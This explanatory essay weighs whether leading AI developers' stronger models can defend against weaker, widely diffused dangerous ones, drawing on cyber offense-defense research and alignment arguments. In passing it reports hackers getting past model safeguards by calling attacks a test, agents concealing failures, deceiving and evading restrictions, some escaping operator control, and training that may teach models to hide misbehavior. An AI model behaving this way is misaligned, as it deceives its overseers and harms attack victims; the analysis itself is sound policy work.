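# Can leading developers' stronger AI systems protect against weaker dangerous ones?

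## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

The developers of the most capable AI systems decide how to train them, which dangerous abilities to test for and who gets access, but they control only their own models. Other developers reach similar abilities months or years later, and some of them are less cautious or have worse intentions. This spread of an AI ability from its first developer to many others is called *diffusion*, and it means that a leading developer can't make the world safe just by being careful with its own models. But the leaders keep improving their systems, so they usually have something stronger than whatever has just spread. One hope is that they could use these stronger systems to repair software before attackers find the flaws, to screen for biological weapons and to watch for attacks.

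*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes much of this spread to better chips and algorithms, which make a given level of AI performance cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of test photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Capabilities can also spread without retraining when a developer publishes a model or someone leaks or steals one. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

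*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to reduce harm from AI. Governments and companies can try to change which abilities developers build and release, or they can take the abilities and their spread as given and change the rest of society so that less harm follows. The paper calls the second approach adaptation, by analogy with adapting to climate change rather than cutting emissions. Controlling abilities gets harder as development costs fall, because a rule covering every system above a fixed level of ability would apply to more and more small developers, and one day perhaps to individual citizens. Defending with stronger AI is a form of adaptation, since it assumes that the dangerous weaker system already exists.

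### Systems and safeguards

A *frontier system* is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, usually held by a few developers. A *lagging system* is less capable and arrives later or reaches more people, but can still do serious harm. Both terms depend on the date, since a lagging system can be as capable as an earlier frontier system.

The *lead* is the time between a frontier system gaining an ability and a lagging system gaining it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures the lead in cyber security by finding which older frontier model a new lagging model matches. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on tests of single skills, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer exercises in simulated networks. The lead was therefore about four months on the single-skill tests and seven on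 the longer exercises.

GLM-5.2 is an *open-weight model*, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or modify it on their own machines. People can use a *hosted model* only through its provider's servers, where the provider can watch and refuse requests. The provider can also close a user's account, but a developer cannot take back an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

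*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and account checks that a developer adds to stop misuse. A developer can keep enforcing them on a model it hosts, but users can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that a small team with the parameters can remove safeguards cheaply. Some developers also run *trusted access* schemes, which give vetted defenders models or capabilities that the public does not get.

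### Three threats

People may misuse a lagging model. The relevant measure is *uplift*, how much a model raises a person's ability to do something compared with having no such model. A model that enables a thief with no programming skill to break into a company's network provides far more uplift than one that saves an expert an afternoon. Misuse is not confined to lagging models. Mother Jones, citing a report by The Information in October 2026, described hackers who largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions across Latin America with help from models by three companies, including Anthropic. They apparently got past some safeguards by telling the models that the work was a test in a harmless environment.

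A lagging system may also act on its own, pursuing a goal nobody gave it. Bernardi and colleagues note that such a case need not involve a user, so there may be no criminal to find or to deter with the threat of prison. The evidence so far is mostly of smaller failures. A Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions by agents built on Chinese models. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped its operators' control, as agents at US companies had.

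The remaining threat is a rival state. A state can pay for its own training runs, may not lag by much, does not have to wait for others to publish, and is much less deterred by prosecution than a thief is. Pilz and colleagues list states among the actors that may try to steal a leader's parameters. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a restricted program for defenders, names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored cyberattacks.

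### Flaws, fixes and the price of stopping an attack

Much of the evidence comes from software security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. Someone may know about a vulnerability and still be unable to exploit it.

Models differ in the same way. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives figures that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, comparing its model GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organizations. On a test of spotting and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified the numbers.

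A *patch* is a repair to flawed software. As with a car recall, the developer issues the fix, but each machine stays vulnerable until the fix is installed. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines, and some machines never get the fix. PHP, a programming language, runs a large share of the world's websites, and 73% of PHP installations were on versions without active support, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). *Hardening* means changing a system so that attacks on it fail or do less damage. It includes patching and other changes, such as switching off a feature nobody needs.

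The *offense-defense balance* is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. Graffiti favors the attacker because a can of paint costs a few dollars, while guarding or cleaning the wall costs far more. AI can lower costs for both sides, but not necessarily equally. Pilz and colleagues suspect that defenders are at a disadvantage in biology, since even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model.

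### Four kinds of defense

In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, a criminal uses a model to write personalized emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, gains access to its files and sells them to a foreign government. The company could have made its employees' contact details harder to find (avoidance). It could have trained staff to recognize such emails, installed software that warns of them, or required a colleague's approval before anyone opened the most sensitive files (defense). It could also have planted false documents among the real ones to make the stolen files worth less to the buyer (remedy). The paper sorts these measures by where they interrupt the chain from use to harm to wider damage. Sorting them by what the defender does, and so by what the defender needs, gives four kinds.

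A stronger AI is most obviously useful for *removing weaknesses in advance*, because a model that reads code better than the attacker's model can find a flaw earlier. Somebody then has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it, publish it and get it installed. The PHP project, on which many websites depend, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. According to Mother Jones, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, called the work of fixing a serious PHP flaw in October 2026 slow and manual, and suggested that governments might have to repair other people's servers themselves. Doing that would take legal authority as well as engineers.

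*Detecting and blocking attacks* can also require a stronger AI, because the defender's system has to recognize what the attacker's system produces. How much AI the defender can run matters too. Pilz and colleagues observe that a large developer can run more copies of its model, or faster ones, even if the model is hardly better than the attacker's. But a model cannot block an attack on a machine that sends it no data, so this defense depends on people agreeing to install sensors and share the recorded data.

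*Limiting damage and recovering* mostly takes money and planning. For attacks on power, water and similar services, Bernardi and colleagues suggest spare capacity, rapid repair plans and compensation schemes. A hospital with good backups can restore its records even if the attacker's model was more capable than the hospital's.

*Acting against the attacker* is mainly a matter of law and diplomacy, such as arrests, sanctions and agreements between countries to pursue offenders. Military writers distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens attackers with consequences, from deterrence by denial, which makes the attack hard to carry out. AI may help trace who was responsible, but a court or government has to punish them. The provider of a hosted model can also close the attacker's account, but nobody can do that when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

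### A relative lead and an absolute threshold

A defender can have a better AI model than an attacker even when the attacker's model is good enough to be dangerous. The framework that Pilz and colleagues use to describe diffusion shows how both can be true at once.

Write fₜ(i) for the performance that an investment of i dollars in computing buys at time t. Better chips and algorithms raise f as time passes. Suppose that some dangerous ability, call it X, appears in any AI model whose performance reaches a level P. The biggest spender gets there first, at time 1. A mid-sized company follows at time 2, and at time 3 an individual with a small budget arrives too. At time 3 two things hold:

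- f₃(leader) > f₃(individual). The leader's model is still better, perhaps by a wide margin. This is the *relative lead*.
- f₃(individual) ≥ P. The individual's model has ability X all the same. This is the *absolute threshold*.

The simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that improvements reach everyone equally. When Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, the relative lead grows, because the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their discoveries to themselves. Neither change affects the threshold P, so the leader can pull further ahead every year while more people cross it.

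In tests by the security firm Irregular, reported by The Straits Times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten simulated multi-stage attacks. In similar but not identical tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once. Astra has a large relative lead on those numbers, but someone whose network resembles one of the three that GLM-5.3 got through may care more that it succeeded at all.

Which inequality decides the outcome depends on the kind of contest. In automated share trading, the faster trader wins even with a tiny advantage, so the relative lead decides the outcome. Setting fire to a barn takes one working match, however good the fire brigade's equipment is. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that cybercrime is more like arson. He says most criminal groups are not held up by any one difficult task, so the stronger restricted model matters less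 to them than a weaker one that they can run privately and that helps a little with everything.

People who expect stronger AI to protect everyone else assume either that most contests with lagging systems resemble trading or that defenders can use their lead to raise P. For example, once a network's owner has fixed the easy flaws, breaking in takes a better model. Doubters think that for some harms P is low and will stay low, so any lead, however large, only delays the point at which many people can cause them. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement.

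### 2026 in outline

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit software flaws largely without human help. Anthropic gave access to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, but not to the public. In August, after a two-week delay for safety testing, Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened its skill at building exploits to that of Mythos Preview. The same month, researchers working with AI models found two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, a forum user leaked details on October 20, and the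 PHP Foundation released patches on October 21. The internet company Cloudflare soon counted millions of attempts. By the end of the month, Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* described attempts as widespread and confirmed break-ins as much rarer.

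## Why might stronger AI systems protect against weaker ones?

Well before 2026, people argued for different reasons that stronger AI should be used to defend against weaker AI. Some expect leading developers to always have better models than everyone else. Others count on defenders having more computers, more warning, or AI systems they can trust. These arguments make different assumptions, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

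### The biggest spenders find dangerous abilities first

Pilz and colleagues attribute the falling cost of AI to better chips and better algorithms, and give a rate for each. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet about every nine months. Over four years, those rates would cut training costs by a factor of about 160 (4 from chips and 40 from algorithms), not far from the roughly 200-fold fall for ImageNet between 2017 and 2021.

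They name two effects of this, and both appear in the earlier example of ability X. The *access effect* lowers the price of a fixed level of performance, so the individual eventually gets X too. The *performance effect* raises the performance a fixed budget can buy, so the leader still has the better model when that happens.

They expect the largest investors to find dangerous abilities first. A model's measured performance, such as how well it predicts the next word, improves steadily as its developer spends more, but what people can do with the model may change more abruptly. A cheap language model struggles to write coherent sentences, and at some level of spending the sentences become good enough to run a chatbot. The biggest spender reaches each of these points first, whether the new ability is solving mathematics problems or breaking into computers.

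Without careful testing, the company may still discover a dangerous ability only after the public has the model. Some dangerous models may also take so little computing that a smaller developer could build them before any large investor does. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much computing as the language model GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think that tools like it could help people make biological weapons.

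Where leading developers do reach a capability first, the performance effect gives them stronger models to defend with. They could offer software that detects and responds to attacks by less capable models, or that automatically spots disinformation. Whether this works depends partly on the offense-defense balance and partly on the size of the performance gap. The gap is widest against an individual with a small budget and narrower against an authoritarian state or a rich, irresponsible company. It also shrinks as performance on a task nears its ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room to do better and can only run more copies.

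Governments may need to be involved because there are limits to what companies will do, or are allowed to do, on their own. Developers might not build defenses unless somebody pays them, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments hire them or set up joint projects. A defensive system may also need permission to enter sensitive networks and act there without a person approving each step. Protecting people from AI-written manipulation might involve reading their private messages, and governments would have to decide how much of that to allow. The paper also recommends that leading developers share with governments what they learn about dangerous abilities, so that officials can prepare before those abilities spread.

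The paper acknowledges substantial caveats. If developers can't control their most capable models, they can't safely use them as defenders. Careful developers may also lose some of their lead by putting safety ahead of performance, which would weaken a plan that depends on their being ahead.

### More computers on the defending side

A defender with more computers might win even without a better model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a July 2024 letter on open-source AI that larger actors with more computing power can keep smaller bad actors in check. For example, a thief and a bank might download the same model, but the bank could run thousands of copies to inspect its own systems. The defender doesn't need to keep anything secret, so this argument is compatible with publishing a model's parameters.

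Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar case. He argued that attackers lack the means. Business Insider reported his remark to Wired in December 2023 that criminals or terrorists would need money, talent and 2,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) in a place where nobody could detect them. He also argued that attackers could still lose even if they had AI. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, an interview for TIME, Perrigo asked him what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate built that aim into an AI. LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with smarter, good systems taking down the bad ones, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have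 a legal monopoly on force.

The remark about 2,000 GPUs is outdated. It may describe what a group needs to train a large model, but someone who downloads a model only has to run it. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that can carry out multi-step tasks on a PC with one consumer GPU. Glimmer is fairly small, and an attacker who wants to run a large model against thousands of targets at once still needs a lot of chips. The need for chips limits the scale of attacks more than it limits who can attempt one.

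The comparison with police has a different weakness. Police protect people who own no weapon, but a clinic that runs no defensive AI gains little from law-abiding people owning most of the world's chips. The argument works only if the defenders' computing power is used to protect the places that attackers target. People also disagree about who receives such protection and how much power the protectors gain.

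Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, describes a "balance of power" as the foundation of safety. In his 2024 letter large actors checked small ones, but by 2026 he wanted individuals, businesses, governments and competing AI systems all to check one another. Sunnetci reports that he also wanted governments and leading developers to work together on flaws in critical infrastructure, without delaying new models. Meta had meanwhile become less open. Griffin and Wagner write in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that it had begun to favor models that it could keep proprietary, although it planned to publish the parameters of a version of its more powerful Muse Spark. A company that releases a weaker model and keeps a stronger one preserves its lead, whether or not its chief executive thinks a lead is necessary.

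David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, comparing the idea to the claim that more guns in the hands of law-abiding citizens make society safer. He noted that Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how two nuclear powers could avoid war, whereas this balance would have 8.3 billion participants. Even if the balance eventually held, a period of severe attacks might come first. Zuckerberg's proposal to repair infrastructure could reduce that danger, but it also requires time, because the repairs would have to come before the attacks.

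Wroe added that Zuckerberg had exempted biological threats from the strategy, and concluded that the strategy can't be very reliable against cyberattacks if the most dangerous use needs an exception. This seems too quick. Software and biology could have different offense-defense balances, so someone can consistently trust the strategy for one and not the other. The exception does mean having more computers isn't a general answer to dangerous AI.

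### Time to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, puts less weight on the strength of the defender's model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she grants that AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that society can't now reliably stop them. But she disagrees that only strict nonproliferation, a lasting effort to keep such AI away from most people, can manage the risk.

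Toner's example of that position is a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting the parameters of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into the models. She doesn't oppose these measures in themselves, but she thinks they can't keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely.

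Toner explains why with a chart. One line rises because the best model costs more to train each year. Triangles along that line slope down to show the access effect, in which the cost of reaching a given capability falls over time. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI has what Toner calls a *frontier target*, and it can watch the few organizations that can afford to train the best models. A government that wants to stop anyone from getting AI help with making smallpox has a *fixed-capability target*, and the cost of reaching that capability follows one of the downward slopes.

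Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. She says an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

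Toner's alternative is to use the delay. She calls the period when frontier systems have an ability and widely available ones do not an *adaptation buffer*, because defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer can start earlier if tests show that a frontier system will soon have the ability. If tests in January predict a dangerous ability that a frontier system gains in April and a public model gains in September, defenders have eight months' notice, although the lead is five months. OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

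Better forecasting is therefore one way to gain time. Another is to delay the open release of the most capable models, which Toner supports as a limited measure. She considers it valuable that developers now keep the newest models private and that open equivalents follow months or years later.

Much of what Toner wants people to do with the time doesn't involve AI. Her examples cover every category in Bernardi and colleagues' framework. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could keep an attacker from getting the materials (avoidance). A universal flu vaccine, or security software built with the newest models, would make an attack less effective (defense). Plans for economic recovery after a large cyberattack would reduce the harm (remedy). Toner stresses that she isn't an expert in these fields and means the examples as illustrations. Of the four, only the security software clearly depends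 on a frontier system.

Some people have told her that frontier systems solve the problem by themselves, because defenders could use a GPT-6-level model against hackers with a GPT-5-level one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one use of the buffer. But a better model helps if someone puts it to work in time, and a hospital with an outdated network may take the whole buffer to arrange that.

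Toner also prefers this approach because local governments, companies and individuals can all make useful preparations, whereas strict nonproliferation depends on a huge amount of international coordination. But she doesn't promise that it will work. New threats could arrive faster than institutions can respond, or someone could find a technique that makes an already public model much better at hacking, giving defenders very little notice.

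Toner's argument doesn't cover competition between states over the most advanced AI, where she thinks controls on chip exports are more realistic. It also doesn't cover loss of control, in which AI systems themselves act against people's wishes. Societies have often adapted to criminals' use of new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would be enough there.

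### Safe AI against unsafe AI

Toner sets aside the danger of *misaligned* AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worries about this danger. He compares the situation to a race through a minefield, where a developer who moves too fast may cause a disaster and one who moves too slowly may let someone less careful get ahead.

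Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* divides success into two stages. Developers first have to build safe AI that is roughly as capable as a person. They then have to reduce the risk that someone else deploys a dangerous system even though a safe way to build AI exists. For the second stage, Karnofsky hopes that careful developers and governments will join forces until they outnumber the careless ones and can slow or stop them.

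If many people already use safe AI to find and repair security flaws, a dangerous system of similar ability has fewer flaws to exploit. It may also have more trouble earning money or winning allies when it has to compete with safe systems. Governments could use safe AI to look for dangerous projects, and developers could use it to research how to make the next models safe. Karnofsky recommends waiting until a system is safe enough and then deploying it urgently.

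Karnofsky thinks a small lead for the careful side could compound into a large one. He suggests that even a lead of several months could allow an enormous amount of safety research, because the developer's AI systems would do the work. But a lead compounds only if the careful developer improves faster than its rivals. Suppose two developers each double their research capacity every four months, and the careful one is four months ahead. It always has twice the other's capacity. If its AI systems shorten its doubling time to three months, it has four times the other's capacity after a year and eight times after two. The time it spends checking safety makes it harder to improve faster than its rivals.

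The plan also depends on knowing which systems are safe. Karnofsky points out that training an AI to stop misbehaving may instead teach it to hide the misbehavior until people can no longer stop it. A developer also has an incentive to believe that its own models are safer than other people's. Karnofsky thinks ordinary commercial incentives won't produce the caution this requires, so the plan relies on companies doing things that cost them money.

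Some people think attack is so much easier than defense that they expect catastrophe even if aligned systems greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Karnofsky finds that plausible but doesn't think it is the right default guess. He discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic and owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had joined Anthropic himself by July 2025, when he told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was about a 50% chance of things going well even if people stayed reckless. He added that people were taking far more risk than they should.

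### Copying the other side's strategy

Karnofsky wants aligned systems to outnumber misaligned ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives one answer to how much greater numbers would help. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can put to different uses later, such as money or control of a company.

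The name comes from game theory. In tic-tac-toe, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

Christiano makes the argument in terms of shares of resources. If unaligned AI controls a tenth of the world's resources, the rest can be divided into nine groups of the same size. Each group can do something equivalent to whatever the unaligned AI does, so the unaligned AI should end up with about a tenth of the influence. On this assumption, people can keep most of the influence without a lead over unaligned AI, as long as they hold most of the resources and use them equally well. In practice, that means having aligned AI that is about as effective as unaligned AI.

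The assumption is about influence, so applying it to attacks requires some care. A gang that wants to poison a reservoir isn't competing for a share of anything, and the town can't protect its water by copying the gang. The assumption also doesn't help when an attacker needs few resources to do the damage. Models of how a weaker attacker can win cover that case.

Christiano made the assumption for the sake of argument, and he names ways it can fail. Many people care less about the distant future than an AI with long-term aims would, which he thinks may give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing how the contest works afterwards. He also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers learn how to align AI, many people may not bother to do it, and whatever aims their systems end up with would gain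 influence.

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised further doubts in the comments. He argued that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the value the future might have had. He also saw a conflict between respecting a user's wishes and competing well, since users make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the user wouldn't have to understand the strategy. A person could want to make money and stay in control of it, and an AI trained with help from a still smarter one would know which resources were worth acquiring. That answer moves the difficulty into building the AI, because users have to trust a judgment they can't check.

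### What has to be true

In this table, "aligned defenders" means AI systems that do what the people using them for defense intend.

| Argument | A lead | Time | Willing users | Aligned defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues: leaders' better models | Yes, though more copies may make up for a small one | Enough to build defenses before the ability spreads | Governments that pay, and network owners who let the AI in | Yes |
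| Zuckerberg and LeCun: more computing power | Not in the quality of the model | Enough to avoid severe attacks before a balance forms | Very many people and organizations | Yes |
| Toner: adaptation buffer | Some delay before the ability is widely available | Yes, this is the main requirement | Utilities, hospitals and governments that change their practices | Only for the measures that use AI |
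| Karnofsky: safe AI against unsafe AI | Even a few months, if it grows | Enough for AI systems to do safety research | Developers and governments that accept commercial losses | Yes, this is the main requirement |
| Christiano: shares of resources | No | No head start, if speed alone does not decide the contest | People who keep their resources out of unaligned hands | Yes, and about as effective as unaligned AI |

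## When does a weaker attacker still win?

Attack and defense are usually different jobs, so a defender often can't copy the attacker's strategy as Christiano's assumption requires. A defender with better AI, more money and more staff than the attacker can therefore still lose if the attacker's job is easier.

Much of the thinking about whether attack or defense is easier comes from computer security. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from that literature that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and assessed how better AI would affect each. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls his assessments preliminary. The equal counts don't show that the two sides are evenly matched, since one argument may outweigh several others, but the lists help to show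 what a better model can and can't change.

### Why a better defender can lose

An attacker needs only one opening. If a company updates 199 of its 200 servers, the attacker can use the one it missed. A failed attempt usually does a gang little harm, so it can try again the next week unless the failure exposed its methods. The defender has to stop every attempt, and an attacker who gets in can decide then whether to steal files, corrupt them or switch off the power.

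The attacker also chooses whom to attack and when. Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organization's files and demand payment, don't have to beat a well-defended bank if a poorly defended school will pay. Someone who wants to cause a blackout can wait for a very cold week, or for the day a new vulnerability becomes public.

Mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines and disrupted many other businesses, so administrators have good reason to test an update before they install it. Criminals have less reason to test their programs, because one that crashes half the machines it reaches can still work on the rest.

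Defenders often have to persuade other people before they can act. Lohn notes that purchasing rules can delay a new security tool for a long time, and that staff may need approval before they wipe an infected computer. Attackers can load a new AI tool onto a network without asking anybody. Where approvals take most of the time, faster AI progress helps attackers more, although an organization can approve new versions of a product in advance. The law also restricts companies much more than criminals who ignore it. A company generally can't break into an attacker's computers, even to stop an attack.

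Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) similarly argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that, for AI in general, exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending everything. For example, a stronger model can find a forgotten server, but someone still has to agree to switch it off.

### What the defender has that the attacker lacks

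The defender owns the system and can change it. An organization decides which of its machines connect to the internet, who has access to them and which features to offer. Voting over the internet would be convenient, but a government that can't protect it can keep using paper ballots.

A defender can also test its system first, as when a software company attacks its own product with the best available model before release. Lohn adds that if attack tools became widely available, defenders could use them to measure their own risk. If expert-level AI also became widely available, a small organization could set up its defenses about as well as a large company, and might even be harder to break into because it has fewer systems.

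During a break-in, the defender may be able to use a larger model than the intruder. The defender can scan a gigabyte of software with as much computing power as they can afford, while the intruder would have to run a model on the victim's machine or send the data elsewhere, and either could raise an alarm. This advantage disappears when an attacker looks for flaws in open-source software, because the attacker can do so without entering the victim's network.

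Many attacks also have to get past several defenses in a row, such as a firewall, then antivirus software, then a system that looks for unusual behavior, and one mistake may be enough to get the intruder caught. Defenders can add delays, such as requiring a person's approval before anyone encrypts or deletes a large number of files. When one organization discovers a new method of attack, it can warn the others.

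### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) offers a way to weigh these advantages by asking how the balance changes as both sides spend more. Some earlier definitions treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million should beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the amounts spent.

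A wall along half of a country's border gives much less than half the protection of a full wall, because invaders can go round the end. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications, didn't cover the Belgian border, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for leaving the gap. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the defenders might have done better.

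For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for *zero-days*, flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. Let N be the number of flaws in the program, A the attacker's effort and D the defenders' effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker gains, E[S], is then:

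E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of zero-days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws it finds multiplied by the share that the defenders missed. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days when both sides spend one unit and 2.5 when both spend five. The number falls back to 0.9 at nine units each and to zero at ten. Attackers therefore gain from early increases in both sides' spending and defenders from later ones, a pattern Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

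The attacker's spending follows the same pattern. To expect to find one zero-day, the attacker must spend about 1.1 units if the defender spends one, only two if the defender spends five, and ten, enough to find every flaw in the program, if the defender spends nine.

Better AI finds more flaws for the same money, so in this model it works like a bigger budget for both sides. If both sides' tools improve at the same rate, early improvements help attackers and later ones help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and did so faster than new flaws appeared.

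For conflict in general, they set out four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern, although it could also arise without all of them:

- Defenders who cover a point fully can hold it.
- With enough spending, defenders can cover every point fully.
- With less spending, they leave gaps that an attacker can use.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it gets through somewhere.

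Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles. Each interceptor has probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is one half, Q is 1 and both sides fire the same number, half the missiles hit the ship on average, so two missiles produce one hit and 200 produce 100. The defender therefore does worse as both sides fire more. The ship could avoid this only by filling the air with interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

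Software suits defenders better because a properly repaired flaw stays repaired. It's less clear that defenders could cover every weak point against fraudulent emails, since an employee who spots one today may fall for another tomorrow. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such emails and attacks with pathogens to future work.

### An illustration with ten flaws

We can't tell from the expected number of zero-days how likely the attacker is to get in at all. In an invented example, a program has ten flaws, any one of which is enough for a break-in. The attacker finds each flaw with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each flaw with probability d before the attacker can use it. All of these events are independent.

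The attacker can use a particular flaw only by finding it when the defender hasn't fixed it, which has probability a(1 − d). The probability that none of the ten flaws is usable is (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰, so the attacker gets in with probability:

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))¹⁰

| Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender finds and fixes each flaw (d) | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
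| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% | 5% |

The first four rows show the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. The program becomes less safe when both sides improve from 10% to 50%, and it becomes much safer only when both are very good.

The defender has a lead in the last two rows. Against a defender who fixes 90% of flaws, an attacker who finds only half of them still gets in 40% of the time, compared with 61% for an attacker who finds 90%. Raising d from 90% to 99% cuts the weaker attacker's chance to 5%, because it leaves a tenth as many flaws open.

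A bigger program needs even more thorough repair. With 100 flaws instead of ten, the last row's chance of a break-in rises from 5% to 39%. A gang that doesn't care which organization it robs has a similar advantage. If it can try 20 organizations, each running a different program with a 5% chance of a break-in, it has a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

Layers of defense, by contrast, lower an attacker's chances. Suppose the attacker has to break through three different programs in a row, with a 40% chance of beating each one. The chance of getting through all three is about 6%, so several mediocre defenses may protect a network nearly as well as one excellent one.

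The illustration also shows why finding flaws isn't enough. Suppose the defender's AI finds 99% of the flaws, but defenders install only 60% of the fixes in time. Then d is about 59%, and an attacker who finds half the flaws gets in 90% of the time. A better model for finding flaws would barely lower that rate, since the defender's AI already finds nearly all of them. The share of flaws that defenders repaired in 2026 is therefore as important as what their models could find.

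Pilz and colleagues think the offense-defense balance may matter most near a performance ceiling, where the leader's advantage shrinks. In the illustration, the break-in rate settles at 9% if both sides' performance is capped at 99%, and at 94% if it is capped at 50%.

### When both sides find the same flaws

So far the illustration has assumed that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's. Lohn describes how, under this assumption, an attacker can get past a far superior defender. Suppose the defender's AI finds and blocks a million likely methods of attack and the attacker's weaker AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if even one of the thousand isn't among the million.

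But the stronger AI may find everything the weaker one finds and more. The defender's million methods would then include all of the attacker's thousand, and the attacker would need an equally capable AI to succeed. Lohn doesn't say which case is more realistic. It probably varies with the software and the models.

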